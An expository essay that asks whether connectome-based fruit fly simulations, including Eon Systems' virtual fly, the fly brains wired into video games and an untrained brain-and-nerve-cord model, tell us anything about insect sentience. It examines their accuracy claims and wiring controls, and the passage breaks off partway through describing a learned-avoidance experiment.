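# Whether reproducing fruit fly behavior in simulation bears on insect sentience

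## The question and the terms it needs

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is an insect about three millimeters long that biologists have bred and studied for more than a century. It is one of the few animals whose nervous system researchers have mapped down to individual connections between nerve cells. They have used those maps to build computer models, some of which now control a simulated body that walks, grooms, feeds and follows odors. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, including pain and pleasure. Scientists disagree about whether living flies have it. The models raise the further question of whether a working copy of the fly's wiring could help settle that disagreement, or could have experiences of its own.

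Public discussion tends to mix these matters. In September 2026 a research team published the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and within two weeks programmers were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded to worries that someone had uploaded a fly, that the upload was conscious, and that people were torturing it. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) admitted to "moral queasiness" about the same demonstrations, partly because the wiring came from a living insect and partly because sentient software might one day develop from it.

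The topic raises at least three questions. Can we learn from a successful simulation whether living flies feel anything? Does the simulated fly feel anything while the program runs? And how much biological detail does experience require? It might require only the pattern of connections between neurons, or also the chemistry around them, or even living cells.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Living flies might feel pain because of something in their tissue that no programmer has copied, in which case a simulated fly could behave just like a real one and feel nothing. A simulation might also match the behavior of an animal that has no experiences. How far anyone can argue from the insect to the program depends on the question about detail. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, describes the division among theories. Some tie a mental state to a specific neural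 structure, which would mean that a model without that structure has no experience however well it behaves. Others allow "multiple realization", meaning that quite different physical systems can produce the same mental state. A model might then have experiences, though it would still have to reproduce whatever process matters.

### Sentience and its neighbors

The word "consciousness" has at least three uses, which Overgaard distinguishes as self-awareness, knowledge about objects, and subjective experience. Sentience means subjective experience. The usual test comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone tastes sugar or burns a finger. Pain is only one kind of experience, so an animal could in principle have visual experiences of color but never feel pain.

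Intelligence is different from sentience. Overgaard points out that computers and robots arguably know enough about their surroundings to navigate or communicate, and that we can explain this without crediting them with feelings. Self-awareness is different too, since an animal might feel hungry without any notion of itself as the one who is hungry. Webb reserves "consciousness" for self-awareness, a common usage that often causes confusion. Responsiveness is the easiest of the three to mistake for sentience. A patient under general anesthesia feels no pain, but their heart rate and blood pressure still rise when the surgeon cuts.

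Researchers can ask people what they experience. They can also use indirect measures, such as a choice between two buttons or a pattern of brain activity, but as Overgaard explains, researchers first had to check each of those against people's reports. Insects give no reports, so researchers can't calibrate an indirect measure on them, and a measure calibrated on human brains does not transfer to a nervous system with such different parts. Researchers therefore work with markers, which are behaviors or brain features that count as evidence, though not proof, that an animal is sentient. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* says that most research on animal pain makes it more likely that animals feel pain without ever establishing it.

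### Nociception and pain

Someone who touches a hot pan pulls the hand away before the burn hurts. The biologist Elwood, of Queen's University Belfast, uses this example to distinguish nociception from pain. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the nervous system's response to them, and pain is the experience that usually accompanies it.

The delay comes from the route the signals take through the body. Heat activates nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to stimuli that can damage tissue. Their signals enter the back of the spinal cord and pass to motor neurons in the front, which make the arm muscles contract. *Nociception versus Pain*, a short guide from the University of California, San Francisco, places this circuit mainly in the spinal cord, although the brain can strengthen or weaken the response. Signals also travel up to the brain, and pain begins only when the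 brain responds to them.

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defined pain in 2020 as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. The IASP also notes that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and that an animal's inability to communicate does not rule pain out. Pain and nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, can each occur without the other. An anesthetized patient has nociception without pain, while some people feel pain after a stroke with no harmful stimulus. The strength of the two can also vary separately. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* cites human studies in which reported pain changed but reflexes did not, and others that found the opposite.

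Flies certainly have nociception. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* describes nociceptors that detect mechanical, thermal or chemical threats and trigger fast reflexes. People have such reflexes before they feel pain or without feeling it, so a fly's escape from heat is weak evidence that it feels pain. Researchers who study pain in injured flies and bees look for behavior that a reflex would not explain.

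### The fly's nervous system

A fly has a brain in its head and a ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, in its body. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the map that prompted the September demonstrations. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

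The fruit fly brain has two large optic lobes, which process what the eyes see, and a central brain between them. Three of its components matter most for the behavior of simulated flies.

The central complex is a group of regions in the middle of the brain that tracks the fly's heading and guides its steering. Part of it works as a compass, with neurons arranged in a physical ring. As the fly turns, a patch of activity moves around the ring to match.

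Flies learn to associate odors with reward or punishment in the mushroom body. Smell receptors on the antennae and mouthparts send signals to the antennal lobe, which relays them to the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. There are a few thousand of these small neurons, and only 5 to 10 percent of them respond to any one odor. They connect to about a hundred output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. When an odor coincides with something bad, neurons that release dopamine weaken particular connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons, which makes the fly more likely to avoid that odor.

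Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. Most types of descending neuron produce a recognizable behavior when artificially activated. The type called DNa02 turns a walking fly toward the side on which it is active, MDN makes the fly walk backward, and a single spike in the giant fiber triggers an escape takeoff.

### What a connectome leaves out

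A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its errors. Mineault estimates that this correction took 33 person-years for FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the male fly map contains about 125 million synaptic connections.

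The product is in effect a very large table that lists, for every pair of neurons, how many synapses run from the first to the second. Classifiers can also predict from the images which transmitter, or signaling chemical, each neuron releases, and so whether it probably excites or inhibits its targets.

Such a table gives the number of synapses between two neurons but no direct measurement of the synapses' strength or delay, or of the two cells' electrical properties. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels on which those properties depend.

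The table also covers only chemical synapses. Some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, also called gap junctions. The giant fiber is partly coupled this way to the motor neuron it drives during an escape. Cells in the antennal lobe use electrical coupling too, and *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) notes that a model with only chemical synapses cannot reproduce this coupling. The paper's model also had no pain or shock sensors, so its author supplied "punishment" by activating a set of dopamine neurons.

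Neuromodulators are also missing. These chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, can change how a whole circuit responds without changing its wiring, as when hunger makes a fly more likely to feed. Finally, a connectome comes from a dead animal, so it doesn't record the constant activity of a living brain. In a model that starts with no activity, inhibitory neurons have nothing to inhibit.

### From wiring diagram to moving body

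To get activity out of a connectome, a modeler has to add a rule for what each neuron does with its input. The most common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it crosses a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied the rule to the whole fly brain, and later modelers have reused their settings. The basic equation is

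$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $v_0$ its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $g$ the input that has recently arrived from other neurons. The term $v_0 - v$ is the leak, which pulls the voltage back toward rest. The constant $\tau_m$, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly all this happens. The input fades as well, on a scale of 5 milliseconds. If $v$ rises above −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches each of its targets 1.8 milliseconds after it fires and changes their input by

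$$\Delta g = s \times n \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses in the connectome and $s$ is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one.

With these settings, the threshold lies 7 millivolts above rest, and one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 millivolts at its peak. It therefore takes about 160 synapses delivering a spike at the same time to make a resting neuron fire. Fewer synapses are enough if they deliver several spikes in quick succession, before the charge leaks away.

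The wiring determines $n$, and the predicted transmitter determines $s$. Everything else is the same for every neuron in the brain. Shiu and colleagues took most of the values from earlier recordings and models and adjusted only one, the 0.275 millivolts. They list what the model omits, including the shape of neurons, gap junctions, neurons that signal without spikes, and the animal's internal state. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation and treats dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory, which leaves out most of neuromodulation.

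An embodied simulation links a model brain to a physically simulated body, so that the body's movements change the brain's sensory input. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes the body as a mechanical model with jointed limbs, realistic proportions and mass, and forces where it touches the ground. Minnick and colleagues use a typical loop. Every 50 milliseconds, the program reads the odor at the fly's antennae and mouthparts and the brightness at its eyes, and converts these readings into firing rates for sensory neurons. It then runs the network for 50 milliseconds and converts the spike counts of the leg motor neurons and certain other cells into leg movements. A physics engine calculates where these movements take the body. The odor and the view change accordingly, and the cycle repeats.

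People write or train the rules for both conversions, which do not come from the connectome. The body is also simplified. Wang-Chen and Ramdya mention rigid parts, crude muscles and missing sense organs. When a simulated fly turns toward a smell, the behavior may result partly from the wiring and partly from the rules at either end.

### Behavioral and biological fidelity

A model's behavioral fidelity is how closely its behavior matches the fly's, and its biological fidelity is how closely its parts and their workings match the fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues draw a similar line between a simulation, which need only produce the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but its answer to a question about a childhood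 memory that the diary never mentions would probably be made up, because nothing in the model corresponds to the memory.

A fly simulation can also have one kind of fidelity without the other. A programmer can write a controller that makes a simulated fly walk convincingly but contains no neurons. A simulated fly with a carefully copied nervous system may still stumble because its legs are modeled incorrectly. Biological fidelity has many dimensions, so a model may include every neuron but no neuromodulation, or have elaborate neurons but guessed connections.

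Researchers don't yet know how much biological detail a model needs to reproduce an animal's behavior well. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, to be answered by building models, comparing them with the animal's activity and behavior, and adding detail where they fail. This procedure works because researchers can measure activity and behavior in the fly. They have no such measurement to show how much detail experience requires, so a model that matches the fly's behavior in every comparison might still lack something that experience needs, or might already contain more than enough.

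## Eon Systems' virtual fly and the game-playing flies of 2026

The brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 had no body. To test it, the researchers made a group of sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate for one simulated second and recorded which of the model's roughly 127,000 neurons started firing. Eon Systems, a startup, later gave this model a virtual body, and several of the hobbyists who put flies into video games reused its settings. Most of the evidence that these simulated brains work anything like a real one comes from the 2024 tests.

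### What the 2024 model predicted

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed mouthpart it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so an observer can see roughly when MN9 is active in a living fly. Shiu and colleagues used MN9 to set the model's one adjustable number, the strength of a single synapse. They chose a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, and tests of the neurons between the sugar-sensing neurons and MN9 are more informative.

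Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. For a broader test, the researchers used optogenetics on 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, breeding flies in which the chosen neurons carry a light-sensitive channel that makes them fire under red light. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also made the fly lift its proboscis.

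Some predictions were unexpected. Earlier work suggested that Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies. In the model they suppressed MN9, although not enough to stop a response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they activated these neurons in living flies.

The model also did well on grooming. A fly wipes its antennae with its front legs when touch sensors in the antennae detect movement. Two groups of these sensors connect to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger the wiping, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In both the model and recordings from living flies, only the first group activated aBN1, although the synapse counts suggest that both should. The second group also seems to excite neurons that inhibit aBN1, though nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

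Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions against experiments, and 91 percent held. Accuracy fell only to 85 to 88 percent when they raised or lowered the adjustable number by 30 percent. The result depended more on their assumption that glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, always inhibits them. When they made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

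### Where "95 percent accuracy" comes from

Publicity for Eon's fly gave a higher number. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints an announcement in which Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross says the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* repeated the figure as a finding about the motor behavior of "the simulated fly", although the 2024 study simulated no fly body.

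The figure most likely comes from the optogenetic screen. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it marked as active and 91 of the 95 it marked as inactive, or 101 of 106 (95 percent). The figure therefore concerns a single movement of the mouthpart, not walking or navigation, in flies that the researchers had fixed to a glass slide with nail polish.

The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 neuron types in the screen lifted the proboscis, so answering "no effect" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of those 14, which is real predictive success but far from 95 percent of a fly's behavior. Shiu and colleagues allowed for this problem by reporting that accuracy falls to 84 percent without the screen.

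### How Eon's fly works

In March 2026 Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand toward slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. Eon Systems followed with a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published model of the fly's body that has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

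The virtual fly's brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the fly's leg or proboscis touches a sugary spot, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons. Virtual dust collects on the fly as it walks and activates the touch neurons of the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads from these neurons through the connectome.

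Next the program reads the activity of a few selected neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and certain antennal descending neurons start grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the only one of these that isn't a descending neuron.

Eon's fly has no nerve cord for these neurons to drive. The program passes their signals to controllers, separate pieces of software that convert a command such as "forward" into joint movements. The controllers were trained through imitation learning, which means they were adjusted until the movements they produced matched recordings of real flies. The body moves for 15 milliseconds between exchanges.

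Eon Systems compares the selected neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. In a real fly, the nerve cord largely fills the engine's role. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the demonstration, puts the cord's neuron count at about 15,000.

Eon also had to decide how strongly each stimulus should drive the sensory neurons and how sharply the fly should turn for a given amount of DNa02 activity. It says it chose these values by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. It had little alternative, because converting firing rates into walking speed requires accurate absolute rates. Shiu and colleagues had warned that the model's absolute rates were unlikely to be accurate and that only broad differences between conditions could be trusted. If the brain model fires too much or too little, a builder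 can hide the error by adjusting the conversion until the fly moves well.

Vision came from a second brain model, which Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, and they trained it on a visual task. Eon fed its activity into the main brain model but called the result somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The video shows a brain full of flickering points beside the walking fly. According to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, those points show the visual model. Viewers were therefore watching activity that had almost no effect on the fly's behavior.

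### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

A couple of days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him calling it "a real uploaded animal" and adding that nobody knows what its experience is. Wissner-Gross told readers that they were seeing a copy of a biological brain making a body move, "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology".

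Eon is much more modest in its technical account. It says that the simulation largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, whereas a living fly's response to the same stimulus changes with hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience. The virtual fly has little that could make sugar matter more at one time than at another. Eon also notes that a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, while its program reads only a handful. The brain model contains circuits that respond to an approaching object and activate escape neurons, but the team had not yet connected these to the body. Eon concludes that its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behavior.

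The word "upload" suggests something stronger than a model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* takes it to mean that a particular animal now exists in another medium and would respond to new situations as the original would have. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in levels. The critique argues that, on this view, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, as was any model that uses anatomical wiring, so the word would no longer mean much.

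The critique is more convincing. A map of synapses may hold traces of what one fly learned, but the 2024 model gives every synapse the same strength and cannot change it. Nobody has compared Eon's fly with the fly whose brain was mapped, and that fly's behavior was never part of the project.

### Flies in Minecraft, Doom and Beat Saber

Eon's brain model used FlyWire, which maps only the brain. The male fly connectome also includes the nerve cord, so programmers could trace a signal from the senses to the motor neurons within one map. Mineault calls the addition of the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulations. *Cell* published the map on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

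Anyone could download the wiring, and *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how one programmer fitted it into an add-on for the building game Minecraft. The programmer dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses, which left about 6.3 million connections and 90 million synapses in a compressed file of 23 megabytes. Each neuron follows the same simple rule as in the 2024 model.

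Other games followed within days. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that on 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth showed a fly brain connected to the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons as a kind of punishment signal. A day later Jessica Paquette posted a version for Super Mario 64, in which Mario jumps and keeps bumping into walls. In another demonstration, a fly played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

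Not all of the builders claimed success. Downes (2026), in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, comments on a project whose model never improved at the game, and suggests that fly brains may be unable to learn Pong. The experiment can't show that, because the basic 2024 model has no rule for changing its synapses. A builder who wants it to learn must add one, and a failure may lie in that addition. *Neural Canvas* (2026), a browser-based simulation, states that its neural activity drives "crafted, illustrative movements".

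### Why most of the games do not close the loop

In a video game, every move changes the picture on the screen. To close the loop between sensing and movement, the picture must also affect the moves through the fly's wiring. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most of them do not show a full path from sensation to movement.

The Beat Saber fly is his clearest case. Its author said that it was overtrained on one piece of music and did not work on others. It also makes little use of visual input. A system like that can hit the blocks by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

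Other projects train what Mineault calls a very flexible policy on top of the connectome. The policy is a separate program that receives the activity of the simulated neurons and learns which buttons to press. If that activity contains any trace of what is on the screen, a powerful enough policy can learn to use it, whether or not a fly's brain would. Others train the connectome itself with backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, which adjusts connection strengths until the output is right. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in both cases. He considers a full loop through an intact connectome an open research problem.

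Another hobbyist measured where the visual signal gets lost. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of the male connectome that takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. In a living fly, the first few stages of the visual system mostly pass signals as gradual changes in voltage, without spikes. The simple model neurons can only send spikes. When the builder fed images into the model's light-sensing cells, the signal died out a couple of stages later, and the neurons that should have carried it onward fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the image.

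The Doom and Mario projects put their images in at these early stages. According to *Fly Rig Anatomy*, both add constant input to keep the cells active, but both still report weak or silent responses further along. The neurons that would steer a real fly therefore receive almost nothing from the screen. The builder of the walking machine also found that any input above a fairly low level sets off about 410 cells in the smell circuits, which then fire 400 times a second and never stop, because model neurons do not tire. A display of such a network can therefore show a lot of activity that does not reflect anything in the outside world.

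### What the wiring contributed to each behavior

The evidence that a behavior comes from the fly's wiring is strongest for feeding. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths in their model and activated the sugar neurons again. The motor neuron MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled wiring. The comparison somewhat favors the real wiring because the researchers had tuned the synapse strength on it, but tuning is unlikely to explain so large a difference. So when Eon's virtual fly starts to eat, the path from taste to mouthpart probably comes from the real fly's wiring, although the builders decided what counts as sugar and how strongly it acts.

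In grooming, the wiring supplies the signal to start, and the controllers supply the movement. An amateur's attempt to rebuild the system shows how much the controllers matter. Eon had published code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, the amateur's blog post, describes writing a new connection and stimulating the antennal neurons. The virtual fly thrashed its front legs in a way that looked nothing like grooming, possibly because of mistakes in how the program calculated the legs' positions.

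Of the virtual fly's behaviors, walking depends least on the connectome. NeuroMechFly could already walk and navigate without a connectome, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points to an earlier video of it that looks much like Eon's. The builders may even have programmed the signal to walk forward. The blogger at first believed that the rebuilt fly was walking toward sugar, then realized that the code was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that makes flies walk forward. The blogger thinks Eon did the same, although Eon names oDN1 as the neuron for forward speed and does not say what activates it.

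Steering falls between feeding and walking in how much it depends on the wiring. Taste signals can reach the turning neurons through it, but the builders set how far the fly turns in response. The critics doubt that the video required even this much wiring. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script would look much the same: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests that a random signal or another animal's brain might also pass for a fly in such a body. *The digital sphinx* tests this idea with the brain of a worm. Eon could have addressed these doubts by running its embodied fly with shuffled wiring, but its account describes no such test.

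The fly's wiring probably contributes very little to how the games are played. The walking machine is a partial exception, because its builder skips the early visual stages and feeds the camera's signal directly into cells that detect motion and approaching objects. From there the wiring carries signals to the right places, but with mixed results. Backward-streaming motion in both eyes, which a fly sees when it moves straight ahead, made the left DNa02 neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one twice a second, which amounts to a command to turn. An approaching object activated the giant fiber, as it should, but made it fire 132 times a second, when a single spike is enough for a takeoff.

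## A fly's wiring run without training: navigation and learned avoidance

In October 2026 Minnick and colleagues published a fly simulation and compared it with copies whose wiring was shuffled, a test missing from Eon's account. They ran the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord together, without adjusting it to improve performance. The simulated fly walked around walls to reach odors and learned to avoid an odor it had approached. The shuffled copies mostly failed to find the odors. But a later attempt to rebuild the simulation suggests that the wiring contributed less to the navigation than this comparison implies.

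### The wiring of one female fly

The wiring comes from the Brain And Nerve Cord connectome, or BANC. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) made it from 7,010 slices of one adult female's nervous system, as they describe in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. A team of 155 people spent about 39 person-years correcting the software's tracing, which left about 156,000 usable neurons. The map still has large gaps, since only 18 percent of the synapses the software detected have an identified cell on both sides.

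Minnick and colleagues simulated all 172,433 cells in the BANC's list of connections, with 35.7 million synapses. The total includes 6,404 cells that are not neurons, but these have almost no synapses. The neurons follow the same equation as in the 2024 brain model, with every setting unchanged. Shiu and colleagues had tuned one of those settings, the synapse strength, on another fly's brain. "Untrained" therefore means only that nobody adjusted the model to navigate or to suit this particular fly.

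Two fixed rules connect the network to the NeuroMechFly body, one for the senses and one for the legs. Nobody trained either of them.

### Which pathways carry a signal

Before adding the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in living flies was already known. For each one, they made one group of neurons fire and recorded whether a particular target responded. They compared each result with a rewired control, a copy of the network in which each neuron keeps the number and sign of its connections but has random partners. A pathway passed if it activated its target, failed to do so in the rewired control, and met a criterion for the animal's behavior that they had written down beforehand.

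Seven tests passed, four passed only in part, and four failed. In the tests that passed, sugar activated the feeding motor neuron MN9, and bitter taste suppressed that response. Two combinations of visual neurons that detect approaching objects activated the giant fiber, which triggers escape. A grooming command activated the front legs, and two types of steering neuron activated the legs more on one side than on the other. In one of the partial passes, the neuron for walking backward activated leg motor neurons, but the model cannot show which direction the legs would move.

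The results fit a rule that a pathway activates its target if it supplies at least about 2 percent of the target's input synapses. LPLC2 visual neurons supply 6.5 percent of the giant fiber's input and made it fire about 45 times a second. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03 percent or less had no effect. The boundary is uncertain because almost none of the tests fell between 0.03 and 2 percent, and it would probably move if the synapses were stronger or weaker.

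One failure in that gap occurred because the model lacks the electrical coupling between the giant fiber and the motor neuron for the jump muscle. The giant fiber supplies only 0.5 percent of the chemical synapses on that motor neuron, and those alone could not activate it in the model. The pathway worked once the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand.

The steering results are weaker than they look. Both types of steering neuron passed because they increased activity in the legs on their own side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, while a real fly turns toward it. A living fly's DNa02 neuron shortens the strides on its own side, which requires lowering existing activity, and a silent network has none. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a weak background input of 2 spikes a second, DNa02 did reduce leg activity on its own side, though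 the effect narrowly missed their threshold. The same background weakened the feeding response until it no longer passed. At 20 spikes a second, only the grooming command still worked. Living brains are never silent, so some of the successes may depend on the simulated network's unrealistic silence.

### Finding odors

The navigation test used nine arenas with 32 odor sources and up to four walls. Each of 20 simulated flies had 20 seconds per arena. The flies shared the same wiring but received different random input. On average they reached 30.25 of the 32 sources, or 95 percent. Rewired flies reached 5.80, or 18 percent. Flies without a mushroom body reached 3.45, not much more than the 2.20 that a random walk at the same speed would reach.

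Another control tested whether the flies were using their senses. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from a run, rotated the fly's starting position by 30 degrees, and replayed the commands while ignoring the network. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources, compared with 94 percent for flies with working senses from the same rotated start. The simulated flies were therefore not repeating a fixed sequence of movements, though the Beat Saber fly may have been.

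Removing the mushroom body abolished approach but left the firing of the leg motor neurons almost unchanged. This fits the wiring analysis by Bates and colleagues, who found that muscles and glands receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body, while the regions for learning and navigation supervise these local loops.

### One number steers the fly

The result looks less impressive once one sees how the simulated fly turns. Every 50 milliseconds the program counts the spikes of the mushroom body's approach and avoidance neurons and calculates a "valence",

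$$v = \frac{A - R}{37.35}$$

where $A$ is the count for approach and $R$ the count for avoidance. It limits $v$ to between −1.5 and 1.5. If $v$ is positive, the program multiplies the stride size of the legs on the side with the stronger odor by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

where $|e|$ grows from 0 to 1 with the difference in odor between the fly's two sides. Shorter strides on that side turn the fly toward the odor. If $v$ is negative, the strides on the other side shrink instead, and the fly turns away.

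The program calculates $e$ directly from the odor in the arena, so the network does not locate the odor. It supplies only $v$, which determines whether the fly approaches and how sharply it turns. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the connectome computes the turn. In a smaller arena with three sources, they fixed $v$ at 1.44, close to the normal fly's value. Flies without a mushroom body then found all three sources, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average.

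In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the whole system from its published description and repeated the test in all nine arenas. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 sources, which fell short of the preset standard for a faithful copy, but the rewired and damaged versions failed much as before.

| Average number of sources reached, out of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
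| Normal wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 6.2 |
| No mushroom body | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 1.9 |
| Normal wiring, odor rule off | not tested | 1.9 |
| Normal wiring, $v$ fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Rewired, $v$ fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| No mushroom body, $v$ fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

With the odor rule turned off, the simulated fly did no better than a random walk, even though its network still produced the usual valence. The wiring made almost no difference when the valence was held constant. Muñoz Arias also tried steering a fly only through its descending neurons, without a handwritten odor rule. It reached 5.0 sources, about as many as when it replayed old commands without sensory input.

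The difference between 95 and 18 percent still reflects the wiring, because smell signals cross four layers of connections to reach the mushroom body's output, and shuffling those connections nearly silences the mushroom body. But the signal that arrives carries very little information. In all 180 normal runs, the mushroom body's average output stayed between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step. The tests with a fixed valence confirm that a constant would have worked just as well.

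### What shuffled wiring can show

The rewired control is also fairly easy to beat, because it can connect a smell neuron to almost any other neuron, including those in the visual system, which contains more than half of the model's neurons. Muñoz Arias also used gentler shuffles. Feeding survived when neurons exchanged partners only within the same cell type, but it mostly disappeared when the shuffle kept the partners and exchanged the synapse counts. Feeding seems to depend more on which types of neuron connect, and how strongly, than on which individual cells connect.

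Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* They simulated the leg circuits of two male flies without training any connection, and compared each with 30 rewired networks. Some of these kept the number of connections between cells of the same leg, side and developmental origin. In one comparison, 9 of the rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real circuit, and in the other, 14 were. But the real circuits were better than any rewired network at coordinating opposing muscles so that one relaxed while the other contracted. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best rewired networks scored 0.14 and 0.08. The researchers chose the overall settings for each network separately, which makes it less likely that the real circuits scored higher because the settings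 suited them.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines that risk. Modelers often adjust the settings that a connectome doesn't specify until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled version. In Liu's model of the mushroom body, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons scored 0.09 higher in memory accuracy than a shuffled version, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with recordings from flies. At the mix of active Kenyon cells that the recordings imply, the model with real wiring could not learn at all.

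Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for both networks and took synapse strengths from a model tuned on real wiring. A rewired fly might do better with its own settings. Muñoz Arias found such a case in the male connectome, where the rewired flies beat the normal ones, 23.6 sources to 19.7, after the valence was scaled separately for each network.

Comparisons of real and shuffled wiring are more convincing when they test where a signal goes. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of the fly larva's brain, the number and strength of connections largely determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go. This mostly holds in the adult models, where real wiring carries sugar signals to the mouthparts and odor signals to the mushroom body, and random wiring usually does not.

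### Turning approach into avoidance

For the learning experiment, Minnick and colleagues allowed some of the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons to weaken. It worked as follows:

1. The fly walks in an odor for six seconds. Each of these synapses keeps a fading record of how much its Kenyon cell has recently fired.
2. The program switches on a punishment signal. While the signal is on, each synapse accumulates weakening in proportion to that record and to the firing of its output neuron.
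3. When the six seconds are over, the program subtracts the accumulated weakening from the strength of the synapse.
4. After six such episodes, the researchers test the fly with the odor but no punishment.

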